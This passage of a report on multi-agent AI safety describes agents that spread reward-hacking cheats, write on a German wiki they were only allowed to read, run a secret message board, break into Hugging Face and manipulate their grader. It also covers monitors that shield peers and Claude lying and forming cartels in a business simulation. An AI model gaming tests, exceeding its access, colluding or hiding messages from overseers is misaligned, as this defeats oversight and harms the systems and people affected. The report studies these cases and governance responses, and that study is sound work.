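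The rates in these experiments may not apply to other models or tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But according to Vaid, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu et al., 2026) found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5. Every task was a programming problem that an honest agent could not pass, which may have made cheating more tempting than in ordinary work.

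### Channels that nobody provided

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show that agents can communicate even when their developer has not given them a way to. In mid-June, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's were looking up information on the web. They were only supposed to read, but they found a way to write on an obscure German wiki. Outside researchers later counted 18,000 posts in which the agents asked for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. Clark reports that this activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI discovered it.

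In the other, more serious incident, agents taking an internal test of their hacking ability set up a secret message board inside OpenAI's software. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and eventually broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After finding the test answers, they studied and manipulated the system that would score them. According to Anderson, OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring systems for this test and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking requests. OpenAI once cleared the message board without realising what it was, and the agents later rebuilt it.

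Both incidents support the warning that agents may find other channels if designers provide none. But they do not show that an approved channel would have stopped the agents from using hidden ones. The agents were partly trying to cheat on their tasks, and an agent trying to hide something has a reason to avoid a channel that its operator reads. The DeepMind agents had less reason to hide, since nobody was punishing cheating or monitoring the run.

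A better test would give the same task to three groups of agents: one with no channel, one with an unmonitored open channel, and one with an open channel where a monitor can penalise cheating. If Paglieri and colleagues are right, the agents with a monitored channel should use hidden channels less than the agents with no channel. It would count against their proposal if penalties only moved the cheating off the monitored channel.

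Another possible advantage of open channels is that honest agents can see what is going on. In the DeepMind study, almost a quarter of the agents objected. Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, knows of no evidence that any agent in the Hugging Face incident reported the others or tried to stop them. He suggests that agents were unlikely to find the hidden board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so few honest agents would have seen it. But the two cases also involved different models, tasks and safeguards, any of which could explain the difference.

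### What it takes to watch many agents

The investigation into the Hugging Face incident shows how hard it is for people to review this much communication. Reading 70,000 messages at one every ten seconds would take about 194 hours. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI working with over a thousand very long transcripts. METR (2026) acknowledges that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The data was also missing a small fraction of the relevant messages and activity.

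AI monitors can read fast enough to catch a cheat as it spreads, but operators must also be able to trust them. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) describes experiments in which models protected other models, run by Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song and colleagues. Song warned that oversight breaks down if a monitor will not report a peer's failures. Some critics attribute the results to the experimental setup.

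Anderson recommends monitors that run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family, since copies of one model may fail together. Even then, if agents still earn more by colluding, training them against a monitor may teach them to collude more subtly or hide messages in ordinary text.

Developers could train agents not to coordinate unless asked. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training models to work as subordinates of other agents contributed to the Hugging Face incident by making the models too deferential to their peers. But Anderson warns against treating collusion as the only danger, because developers also want agents to cooperate and avoid needless conflict.

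Such training can backfire. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training that taught Claude to run a business and resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.8 without it. Training against collusion could similarly make agents less willing to share information or help each other, though the incidents do not show how large this effect would be.

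### What governance proposals ask for

The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution held a workshop in Paris in 2026 on how to govern systems of interacting agents. The workshop brought together 40 experts in fields such as law, ethics and technical research, according to the foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026). The foundation's *New Memo*, published in September, summarises the resulting proposals. Joel Leibo, one of the researchers behind the DeepMind study, commented on drafts of the memo, so the memo and the study are not entirely independent support for open, monitored systems.

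**Multi-agent evaluations.** The memo calls for tests of how agents behave with other systems, including whether they collude or fall under hostile influence. Researchers already run such tests. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied large groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, and *Colosseum* looks for collusion in both messages and actions. AI companies have done less. Anderson found only two examples in system cards, the reports companies publish about new models: Vending Bench Arena and some basic tests of multi-agent abilities for Claude Opus 5. Testing each agent separately is not enough, because a model that behaves well alone may cheat after seeing others do it, as Vaid's agents did.

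**Monitoring.** The proposal is to monitor agents continuously, with automatic systems that can contain a problem as fast as it develops. In the simulated Cournot markets, a simple version that applied automatic penalties sharply reduced collusion. Companies also have their own monitoring systems, but these don't help if someone turns them off during a dangerous test, as OpenAI did. A rule could require developers to keep monitoring on whenever many agents are running, especially if they have also weakened the models' other safeguards.

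**Agent identifiers.** Standardised IDs and registries of models would help people trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* had already called for them, and Tech Policy Press has similarly argued for unique system IDs. The agents on the German wiki said they belonged to OpenAI, but readers could not have confirmed this from the posts. With verifiable IDs, the wiki's owner would have known whom to contact. IDs would also make it harder for a badly behaved agent to return under a new name. However, an agent that breaks the rules may hide its ID, so websites would have to limit what unidentified agents can do.

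The memo calls for a way to identify and report problems before they spread. Companies have begun to disclose incidents voluntarily. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack and let outside investigators examine it. It acknowledged the wiki incident after outside researchers discovered it, and said it was working on a framework for deciding when and how to share such cases. Mandatory reporting would take that decision away from the company whose agents caused the incident. The memo also suggests using liability, insurance and purchasing standards to give companies a financial reason to prevent incidents.
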